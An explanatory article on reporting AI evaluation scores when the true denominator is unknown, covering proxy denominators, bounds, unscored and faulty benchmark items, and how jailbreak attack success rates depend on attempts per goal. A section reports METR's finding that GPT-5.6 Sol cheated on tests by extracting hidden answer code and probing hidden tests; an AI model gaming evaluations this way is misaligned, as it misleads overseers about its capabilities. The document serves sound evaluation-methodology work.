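# Reporting AI evaluation scores when the true denominator is unavailable

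## What a score is divided by, and how that number can be missing

Many scores published for artificial intelligence (AI) systems are fractions. If a language model answers 400 of 500 exam questions correctly, its accuracy is 400 divided by 500, or 80%, and anyone can check both numbers. For other scores, nobody knows the denominator. A company may claim that its system finds most of the security flaws in a program, though nobody has counted all the flaws. A regulator may want to know the share of chatbot uses that end in harm, but nobody logs all the uses. Evaluators then divide by something they do know, such as the number of flaws on an existing list or the number of registered users, and report the result as an ordinary percentage.

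A count is hard to interpret without a number to divide it by. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) gives the example of reported AI harms that double within a year. The systems may be failing more often, but the increase could also come from better reporting, better detection, or twice as much use. Santoro attributes all of this ambiguity to the missing denominator, but a count of uses would settle only whether use had doubled, because better reporting and detection change the numerator.

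### Terms

Discussion of such scores needs eight terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | The count of events of interest | The 30 real flaws that a code-checking model found |
| True denominator | The count or quantity that the claim is about | All the flaws in that program |
| Proxy denominator | A known quantity that the evaluator divides by in place of the true denominator | The 45 flaws that human reviewers had already listed |
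| Target population | The full collection of items, inputs or uses to which a score should apply | Every medical question that patients might put to a chatbot |
| Estimand | The quantity that a reported score should estimate | The share of all those questions that the chatbot would answer correctly |
| Unit of count | What counts as one case | One message, one conversation or one user |
| Precision | The share of the items a system returned that are correct | 30 real flaws among 40 warnings, or 75% |
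| Recall | The share of all the items that exist which a system found or stated | 30 flaws out of however many the program contains |

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains precision and recall with a system that looks for melanoma. Precision is how often the system is right when it flags a risk, and recall is the percentage of all the melanomas that it found. An evaluator can work out precision by checking what the system returned. Recall also requires knowing what the system did not return, which evaluators often cannot find out. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) points out that in document search over large and changing collections, the number of relevant documents is typically unknown, so nobody can compute recall.

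A single reported accuracy can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but their uncertainties differ because generalized accuracy has to allow for the other questions the test's makers might have picked. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The denominator for benchmark accuracy is the number of questions in the test, whereas generalized accuracy refers to a population of questions that nobody has listed.

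When evaluators compare two scores, they are comparing two estimands, the quantities the scores are meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair. They find the same fault in published attack success rates, which report the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, for which an attack on a model was judged successful.

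### How denominators go missing

The remedy depends on why the number is missing. In the mildest case, the evaluator knows how many items the test has but lacks usable results for some of them, perhaps because the run crashed or the grading program could not read the answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that the model Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so its score is 100% when divided by readable answers and 0.2% when divided by all questions.

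Other target populations are too large to list, such as every prompt that a person might type or every reply that a model might give. A claim about "the share of harmful requests that the model refuses" therefore has only a hypothetical denominator. Evaluators test a few hundred requests instead, and the score depends on how they chose them.

In searches, the number of things to be found may be unknown. *Forage V2* (2026) describes AI agents that collect data. In one run, on data about NVIDIA graphics cards, they found 299 legitimate records against an assumed total of 254. Coverage of 118% is impossible, so the paper recommends investigating and raising the total rather than capping the score at 100%. If an agent finds fewer records than the assumed total, the score doesn't reveal that the total is too low.

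Exposure, the amount of use during which a harm could have occurred, can also go unrecorded. In hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. He presents self-driving cars as the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

Finally, some scores must be divided by the best possible result or the total amount of work. A model that shortens a delivery route by 10% may be close to the shortest possible route or still far from it. Claiming that AI does half of an office's work requires a measure of all the work, in hours, tasks or wages. When the best result or the total is unknown, evaluators often use a human baseline instead.

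People tend to choose a proxy denominator because it is convenient. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives examples, including the number of edited tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), tool calls and steps. These measure the size of a job and may have little to do with the opportunity for something to go wrong. The paper also warns about evaluations in which the system's own behaviour affects which cases are scored. For these, it recommends publishing the number of cases scheduled, admitted and scored, along with the rule that connects them.

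### One set of harms, three rates

An evaluator with complete records still has to choose which unit to count. Suppose the evaluator has full logs for two chat systems and has marked every harmful reply.

| Unit of count | System A | System B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12 harmful in 4,000 (0.3%) | 10 harmful in 2,000 (0.5%) | B |
| Conversations | 9 affected of 600 (1.5%) | 8 affected of 800 (1.0%) | A |
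| Users | 6 affected of 200 (3%) | 6 affected of 300 (2%) | A |

B is worse per message and better per conversation and per user. The reversal comes from the length of the conversations, which average 6.7 messages with A and 2.5 with B. In general,

share of conversations affected = (harmful replies per message × messages per conversation) ÷ (harmful replies per affected conversation).

For A this gives 0.3% × 6.67 ÷ 1.33 = 1.5%, and for B it gives 0.5% × 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.0%. A has a lower risk per message but a higher risk per conversation, because its conversations contain many more messages.

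All three rates are correct, and they suit different decisions. A clinic that wants to know how many of its patients will meet a harmful reply needs the rate per user. But that rate also reflects how much people write, which may be a fact about the users rather than the system. A's users send 20 messages each and B's send 6.7. If B's users took to writing 20 as well, and harmful replies clustered on the same people as much as before, B's rate per user would rise from 2% to 6%, twice that of A. (With only 12 and 10 harmful replies, chance could also explain the differences. If every count were a hundred times larger the reversal would remain and chance would be a poor explanation.)

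OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference. Gizmodo converted these percentages to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages, out of some 18 billion messages a week. The percentages differ because there were roughly three flagged messages per affected person, while the average user sent about 22 messages in total. The message count is rough, since OpenAI gave the 0.01% to a single digit and anything from 0.9 to 2.7 million messages would round to it.

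The same release reported that 0.15% of users showed explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.05% and 0.03%. But the suicide figure for messages included implicit indicators and the one for users did not, so the numerator changed along with the denominator.

Santoro lists further units for medicine: every model output, every clinical decision that a model assisted, and every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries would look far rarer per output than per encounter.

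### What survives an unknown total

Some comparisons need no denominator. Suppose that two scanners search the same program, which contains *N* flaws, and that nobody knows *N*. Scanner A finds *a* of them and scanner B finds *b*. Their recalls are *a*/*N* and *b*/*N*. Dividing one by the other removes *N*:

(*a*/*N*) ÷ (*b*/*N*) = *a*/*b*.

Subtraction leaves it in place:

*a*/*N* − *b*/*N* = (*a* − *b*)/*N*.

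Suppose A finds 30 flaws and B finds 20, with 10 found by both. Together they found 40 different flaws, so *N* is at least 40.

| Total *N* | Recall of A | Recall of B | Ratio | Difference | Flaws missed by A and by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 25 points | 10 and 20 |
| 60 | 50% | 33.3% | 1.5 | 16.7 points | 30 and 40 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 1 point | 970 and 980 |

The ratio and the ranking are the same in every row. A reader can use them to choose between the scanners, but not to judge whether the program is safe to release, because a scanner with "1.5 times the recall" of the other could miss a quarter of the flaws or 97% of them.

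The ranking can also depend on *N* when recall is part of a combined score. F1, a common example, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of correct finds divided by the sum of the items returned and *N*. Suppose A issued 60 warnings to find its 30 flaws, while all 20 of B's warnings were correct. A's F1 is then 60/(60 + *N*) and B's is 40/(20 + *N*). B leads if the program has fewer than 60 flaws, and A leads if it has more.

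Pantel, Ravichandran and Hovy (2004), in *Towards Terascale Knowledge Acquisition*, used the ratio to compare two programs that extracted statements such as "an azalea is a flower" from newspaper text. Nobody could count all such statements in the text. Judges checked a random sample of each program's output to estimate its precision, which was multiplied by the number of statements the program returned to estimate how many were correct. The ratio was one program's estimate divided by the other's. On a 15-megabyte collection, the program that matched sentence patterns had about six times the recall of the one that used grammatical analysis. The method needs no list of correct answers, but sampling error in both precision estimates affects the ratio.

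The cancellation works only if both systems face the same *N*. The same condition applies in medical screening trials where doctors follow up positive tests but leave negative ones unverified. Nobody knows how many cases each test missed, so neither test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) can be estimated alone. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* that the ratio of the two sensitivities can still be estimated from the cases detected in two groups of equal size, if the disease is equally common in both.

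They apply their methods to a cervical screening trial that may have violated the condition. More women withdrew when assigned to have a clinician take the sample than when assigned to take it themselves, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk. The groups actually screened could therefore have differed in how much disease there was to find. The scanners would have the same problem if A searched a version of the program with 100 flaws and B searched a version with 50. A's 30 finds against B's 20 would still give a ratio of 1.5, but A's recall would be 30% and B's would be 40%.

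### Bounds and confidence intervals

When the unknown quantity does not cancel out, an evaluator can give a range. Two kinds of range look alike when written down. A confidence interval describes sampling error, which is how much the score might change if the evaluator drew another sample of the same size in the same way. Bounds are the lowest and highest values the score could take given what is unknown.

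Suppose a model gives 800 readable answers on a test of 1,000 questions, and 600 of them are correct. Its accuracy has a lower bound of 60%, if all 200 unreadable answers were wrong, and an upper bound of 80%, if all were right. An evaluator who drops the unreadable answers will report 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 78%. With 100,000 questions and the same proportions, that interval narrows to 74.7% to 75.3%, but the bounds don't change. *Partial Identification with Noisy Covariates* (2022) states the general result: as the sample grows, the confidence interval around each bound shrinks to a point, but the gap between the bounds remains.

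*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls this kind of range, which assumes nothing about the missing values, "worst case bounds". *Measuring What Matters* (2025) computes such a range for its AI Pluralism Index by scoring each unknown indicator as 0 and then as 1. An unknown total can leave the range open at one end. Scanner A's recall is at most 30/40, or 75%, but it could be arbitrarily close to zero because *N* has no upper limit.

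Evaluators can narrow bounds by learning more about the missing cases or by making assumptions about them. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) works through a hypothetical study of 2,000 patients with HIV. Of the 1,400 who chose the drug AZT, 500 died, and so did 500 of the 600 who declined it. The risk of death was therefore 48 percentage points lower among those who took the drug. But nobody saw how either group would have fared under the other choice. If those unseen outcomes can take any value, the drug's effect on the risk of death lies anywhere from 70 points lower to 30 points higher. If the patients who chose AZT are assumed to have been no healthier to begin with, the drug lowers the risk by at least 48 points.

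The conclusion depends on that assumption, which can't be tested with the data. Likewise, in the 1,000-question test, an evaluator who assumes that the unreadable answers were correct no more often than the readable ones may lower the upper bound from 80% to 75%, but should state the assumption beside the number.

A comparison may need confidence intervals as well as bounds, though Richardson and colleagues note that much of the literature on bounds tends to ignore sampling error. In the 1,000-question test, each bound is an estimate from a sample. The lower bound of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, and the upper bound of 80% has one of about 77.5% to 82.5%, so a range that allows for both unreadable answers and sampling error runs from about 57% to 82.5%. A rival model that scored 81% with no unreadable answers would be above the upper bound, but a one-point lead on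 1,000 questions may well be due to chance.

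## Test items that fail, are excluded or are faulty

A test item can drop out at several points between a test's publication and a model's score, and each loss can change the denominator. The table below gives counts for these stages from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the September 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests. SecBench is a set of questions about security knowledge. CTI-RCM asks a model to read the description of a software flaw and give the catalogue number of the weakness that caused it.

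| Stage | Items that remain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published | All the items that the test's makers report | SecBench: 47,910 |
| Released | The items that outsiders can download | SecBench: 3,000 |
| Attempted | The items that the evaluator gives to the model | SecBench: 661; CTI-RCM: 1,000 |
| Parseable | The items for which the grading program can find an answer in the model's reply | CTI-RCM with Gemma-4: 2 |
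| Valid | The items whose answer has an allowed form, such as a real catalogue number | CTI-RCM with Gemma-4: 2 |
| Scored | The items that enter the denominator | CTI-RCM with Gemma-4: 2 or 1,000, depending on the rule |

The researchers attempted only 661 SecBench questions because the release contained no others in English. A score on those questions measures performance on English multiple-choice questions and is not, by itself, evidence about performance on the other 47,249. When an evaluator excludes items by a rule like this, the simplest remedy is to name the narrower target population. A smaller set can also be better, as with CyberMetric, another of the tests, where the researchers used 500 of the 10,180 released questions because people had checked those 500.

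Items lost after the attempt are harder to handle, because the loss depends on what the model wrote. On CTI-RCM, Gemma-4 gave 53 empty replies and 945 that contained text but no catalogue number. The evaluator decides whether those 998 questions stay in the denominator, and most test makers leave that choice open. Of the eight benchmarks in the audit, only one both specified the denominator in its documentation and released code that matched it.

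### Correct answers over valid answers, or over all questions

The audit covered 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. The researchers, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, tested ten models: two proprietary models, four general models that anyone can download, and four that their makers had specialised for cybersecurity. They stored the replies so that they could score the same ones under different rules and attribute any change in score to the rule.

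Let *n* be the number of questions attempted, *v* the number with a readable answer and *c* the number correct. (The audit treats "parseable" and "valid" as the same thing, so *v* covers both.) Correct-over-valid scoring reports *c*/*v*, and correct-over-total scoring reports *c*/*n*. The two are related by

*c*/*n* = (*c*/*v*) × (*v*/*n*).

Correct-over-total is therefore the accuracy on readable answers multiplied by the share of answers that were readable. The researchers use the term "denominator inflation" for the higher scores that result from leaving out the unreadable answers. They list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two rules differ by more than five percentage points. Neither proprietary model is among them. Four of the widest gaps are these:

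| Model and task | Correct | Readable | Attempted | Correct-over-valid | Correct-over-total | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-RCM | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, questions on types of weakness | 91 | 91 | 964 | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Foundation-Sec, true-or-false questions on known flaws | 7 | 9 | 466 | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4, true-or-false questions on known flaws | 56 | 66 | 466 | 84.8% | 12.0% | 84.8% |

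(Outside CTI-RCM, the counts of correct and readable answers are worked out from the audit's percentages.)

For the last column, the researchers repaired the test procedure and ran the models again. They standardised the prompts and the limits on reply length, and had another language model pick out each answer by its meaning rather than its format. In these four cases, the repaired score is much closer to correct-over-valid than to correct-over-total. The models could answer most of the questions, but the original procedure had failed to get readable answers from them.

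Denominator inflation also affects scores that aren't simple counts of right answers. In one AthenaBench task, models estimate a flaw's severity and earn points according to how close they come. The released code leaves out unreadable answers. When the researchers put them back and assigned each one the largest possible error, Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to 0%. Nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9. Because this method assumes the worst case, the new scores are lower bounds rather than best guesses.

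Dividing by all questions is defensible when producing a readable answer is part of the skill being tested. If a security team's software reads the model's replies automatically, it can't use a correct answer in the wrong format. Dividing by all questions is also reasonable when the model is told that missing answers count against it. For example, Epoch AI's instructions for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a test of research-level mathematics, state that a missing answer scores zero.

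None of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks is meant to test whether models follow a format, and some of their prompts cause models to fail. In CyberMetric, models are instructed to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 replied with the literal text "ANSWER: X" on 404 of 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490. Foundation-Sec's score rose from 1.0% to 85.2% after the placeholder was removed and the rest of the procedure was repaired.

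Dividing by valid answers is defensible when the losses have nothing to do with the model or the difficulty of the question, as when a server goes down halfway through a test. The questions that survive are then a fair sample of the questions attempted. The audit's repaired procedure follows this logic: if the grading model fails, the question leaves both numerator and denominator, but if the tested model gives an unreadable answer, the question stays in and counts as wrong. (No grading failures occurred.)

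Correct-over-valid also suits a claim about the answers a model does give, which makes it a kind of precision. But a model could raise it by answering only the easy questions, so the figure means little unless the share of readable answers is reported with it.

Sometimes neither rule helps. SecEval, another of the eight benchmarks, limits replies to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned error messages. The grading program searched those messages for the letters A to D, found a few by accident and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. Because the run contained no answers from the model, the researchers had to run the test again. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

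### Bounds for unscored items

An evaluator who can't rerun the test can still give bounds, by counting every unscored question first as wrong and then as right. If *m* of the *n* attempted questions have no usable score and *c* of the others are correct,

*c*/*n* ≤ accuracy ≤ (*c* + *m*)/*n*.

The bounds differ by *m*/*n*, the share of questions without a score. Correct-over-total is the lower bound. If the evaluator assumes that the model would have been right as often on the unscored questions as on the scored ones, the result is correct-over-valid.

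For Gemma-4 on CTI-RCM, *c* is 2, *m* is 998 and *n* is 1,000. The bounds are 2/1,000 and (2 + 998)/1,000, or 0.2% and 100%. These are also the two scores in dispute, and the run provides almost no evidence about whether the model can do the task.

This range applies to what Gemma-4 would have scored if all its answers had been readable. For the share of correct answers the model delivered under the original procedure, no data are missing and the score is exactly 0.2%. People who disagree about the right denominator may be estimating different quantities.

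The same bounds apply to any partly scored set. *When Sensors Fail* (Huang and Chang, 2026) derives them for forecasts of sensor readings, which go unscored if the sensor is down when the reading is due. Each forecast was a range that should have contained the later reading 90% of the time. In one traffic dataset, only 7.6% of the roughly 1.6 million forecasts issued after long outages could be compared with a reading. The ranges contained the reading in 86.4% of those comparisons, so the success rate for all the forecasts issued after long outages could be anywhere from 6.6% to 99.0%.

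Bounds are more informative when fewer answers are missing. The next table gives them for seven models on the 2,500 multiple-choice questions in CTI-Bench, the benchmark that contains CTI-RCM. The shares of readable answers and the bounds are calculated from the audit's percentages.

| Model | Readable | Correct-over-valid | Correct-over-total | Bounds | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 90% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 67.2–77.5% | 73.0% |
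| GPT-OSS | 86% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 60.4–74.4% | 69.3% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 74% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 49.8–76.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 37% | 66.1% | 24.7% | 24.7–87.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4 | 24% | 52.9% | 12.9% | 12.9–88.5% | 74.4% |
| Foundation-Sec | 84% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 27.8–43.3% | 56.4% |
| Primus-Merged | 1% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 0.2–98.9% | 45.0% |

The choice of rule changes the ranking. Llama-3.3 leads Foundation-Sec by 33 points when only valid answers are counted, but trails it by three points when all questions are counted. The bounds don't show which model is better, because Llama-3.3's range contains all of Foundation-Sec's.

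One model certainly beats another on these replies only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. That holds for 3 of the 21 pairs, in which Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS and RedSage-Qwen3 each beat Foundation-Sec. All three also beat it in the repaired run. Gemma-4 ranks first of the seven in that run, although both original rules had placed it near the bottom.

Foundation-Sec scored 56.4% after the repairs, above its upper bound of 43.3%. This is possible because the bounds hold the readable answers fixed and vary only the unreadable ones. The repaired procedure produced new replies to every question, including those whose earlier answers the original grading program had read and marked wrong. Bounds for unscored items therefore don't cover errors in scored items.

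The number of unscored items also depends on how strictly the grading program matches answers. RedSage-Bench, another benchmark in the audit, comes with three matching rules, none of them identified as official. Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then continued with prose. It scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Evaluators should read a sample of unscored answers before treating them as missing, since a better matching rule may recover most of them.

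### Faulty items and the highest attainable score

A readable answer can still get the wrong mark if the item is faulty. If the answer key is wrong or the task is impossible, a perfect model can't score 100%, and nobody knows what it could score until someone checks the items.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests the model can't see. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

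For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that the bug report never mentioned. One required a function with a particular name, so a working repair that used any other name would fail.
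- In 26 problems, the tests checked for additional features. One bug report described a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 7 problems had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, so it does not show that 297 of the full 500 are faulty. OpenAI picked the 138 because o3 kept failing them, and a test that rejects correct repairs makes a model fail, so the selection favours faulty problems. Suppose that 100 of the 500 problems are faulty, and that o3 struggles with 82 of those and with 56 of the 400 sound ones. An audit of those 138 would find 82 faulty, or 59.4%, although the rate in the whole set is 20%.

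Without such assumptions, the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. It did not examine 362 problems, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests therefore can't be rejecting every correct repair, but some may be too lenient and accept repairs that don't work, a fault that an audit of failures is poorly suited to finding.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a similar figure for wrong answer keys. The researchers flagged a question whenever at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same "wrong" answer. They checked 998 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources with the help of a language model, and found 238 wrong keys (23.8%). They declined to extend that rate to the full benchmarks because they had chosen questions where models disagreed with the key, rather than choosing at random.

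If all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mention a feature that the tests require but the bug report does not spell out. A model that saw the solution during training can score above the supposed maximum.

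An evaluator who corrects the score by removing faulty problems from the denominator also has to remove any solutions to them from the numerator. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. Its corrected score is 369/418, or 88.3%. Dividing the original 400 by 418 would overstate it as 95.7%.

OpenAI later examined SWE-Bench Pro, the test it had recommended as a replacement, this time starting from the whole public set of 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The full set is a reasonable denominator here because the filter covered every task, but the rates will be too low if the filter missed some broken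 ones.

The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks, or 587. If between 200 and 249 were broken, only 482 to 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes, and possibly more than 100, must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, so faulty tests can raise a score as well as cap it.

Epoch AI repaired its FrontierMath test and published new scores. The test consists of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is the hardest group. In June 2026, after a review, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 43. Across all tiers, it corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. If correct answers to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version of that tier.

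Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally reports results on the private ones, so the denominator of its published scores is usually 41. The old version had 48 private problems, so a model that solved six scored 12.5%. If all six survived the review and the model solved nothing else, it would score 14.6% (6/41) on the new version without being any more capable.

How an evaluator corrects old scores depends on where the fault was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults from January 2026. One was in the grading program, so Epoch could regrade the stored answers. The other was in the wording of a problem. Answers to the faulty version could not be used to score the corrected one, so Epoch ran the problem again, but only for models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. For weaker models, the problem was in effect left unscored, and it could have been worth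 1/48, or 2.1 percentage points.

### Runs in which the model cheated

An evaluator may have every result and still not know how to count some of them. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published three estimates of the same ability for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

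METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this from the model's success rate on coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
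|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures suits a claim about what the model achieves within the rules. It may understate what the model could do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the loophole. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. As with unreadable answers, the two treatments give lower and upper bounds on how many tasks the model would have solved without cheating.

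If the evaluator drops runs in which a model cheated, the model's behaviour determines which tasks count. Suppose that two models can each solve 40 of 100 long tasks honestly. One never cheats and scores 40%. The other cheats on 40 of the 60 tasks that it can't solve. Dropping those runs leaves 40 successes among 60 runs, for a score of 67%. If it had instead cheated on 20 tasks that it could solve and 20 that it couldn't, dropping the runs would leave 20 successes among 60, or 33%, which is too low. The evaluator can't tell which case applies without knowing how many of the dropped tasks the model would have solved honestly.

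Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI supplied. METR's usual rule also depends on detecting cheating. Runs with undetected cheating count as successes under all three treatments, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

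## Attack success rates and rare failures

A benchmark's list of questions gives evaluators a denominator, even if they disagree about which questions belong in it. Claims about safety often have no such list. If a developer says that a model almost never gives harmful replies, the obvious fraction is the number of harmful replies divided by the number of possible ones. That denominator is finite but too large to be useful. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write a 100-token reply in 50,000^100 ways, or roughly 10^470.

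Every model with this vocabulary can in principle write the same 10^470 replies, so the harmful share is the same for a cautious model as for a reckless one, and grading every reply would reveal nothing about either model. The models differ in how likely they are to give each reply. Suppose a request had only three possible replies: a refusal, which the model gives 99.8% of the time, and two harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.1%. Two thirds of the possible replies are harmful, but the model gives a harmful reply only 0.2% of the time.

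The usable quantity is therefore the probability of a harmful reply. For one prompt, this is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful replies, which an evaluator can estimate by sampling replies and finding the fraction that are harmful. For a whole model, it is the average of these probabilities over a distribution of prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of hostile prompts and to no others. A test of only hostile prompts will give a rate of 10%. If 1% of prompts in ordinary use are hostile, the rate there is 0.1%.

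The rate also depends on the sampling rule. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a prompt should produce the same reply every time, so its probability of harm is either 0 or 1.

### Attempts and goals

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, an evaluator has to say what counts as success, which harmful goals the claim covers and in what proportions, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the number of attempts per goal. In the studies they reviewed, the definitions were frequently ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation.

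A goal is something harmful that an attacker wants from the model, and an attempt is one try at getting it. Suppose an evaluator tries the same 50 attack wordings on each of 100 goals. Of these 5,000 attempts, 150 succeed, and together they achieve 60 of the goals.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 150/5,000 | 3% |
| Share of goals with at least one success | 60/100 | 60% |
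| Share of goals on which the best single wording succeeds | 12/100 | 12% |

Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as attack success rates, and the label "Top-1" means the 60% kind in some papers and the 12% kind in others.

The main case in the reanalysis is a study by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who compared their attack method with an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. They reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the old. But they generated 392 replies per goal with the new method and only one with the old. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and a judge (here, a program that decides whether a reply is harmful) assessed only that reply.

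The advantage of extra attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
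| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

A method that works once in a hundred tries would score 98% if given 392 attempts, far above a method that scores 31% with one attempt. So the published figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 attempts as well, which was possible because it had already produced 500 candidate prompts for each goal.

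Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts succeeded, but they gave their baseline, the plain request with no attack, only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 88%, give or take four points, and most scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later gave the plain requests 50 attempts each on the same model, at a setting that makes replies highly varied, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the 160 requests. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may not reflect a real difference. An attack that needs 50 attempts should still have to outperform plain requests given the same number of attempts.

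Some of those 160 goals didn't belong in the denominator. Ten concerned political activities that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a model can comply with most of these requests without clearly breaking the policy.

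### From one attempt to many

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* applies to one goal at a time, and putting the average success rate into it gives the wrong answer if success rates differ between goals. For example, two models could each comply with 20% of single attempts across 100 goals. The first always complies with 20 of the goals and never with the other 80, so 49 attempts at each goal achieve the same 20 goals as one attempt. The second has a 20% chance of complying on each attempt at any goal, so 49 attempts at each will almost certainly achieve all 100.

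Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their own runs. As they made the replies more varied, the share of single attempts that succeeded stayed near 20% at all but the most extreme settings. The share of goals with at least one success in 49 attempts rose, because more goals now had a small chance of success.

An evaluator who can afford only a few attempts per goal can estimate how *p* varies and extrapolate from that. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. Averaging the formula over that curve gives the expected success rate after *N* attempts:

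1 − B(*α*, *β* + *N*)/B(*α*, *β*),

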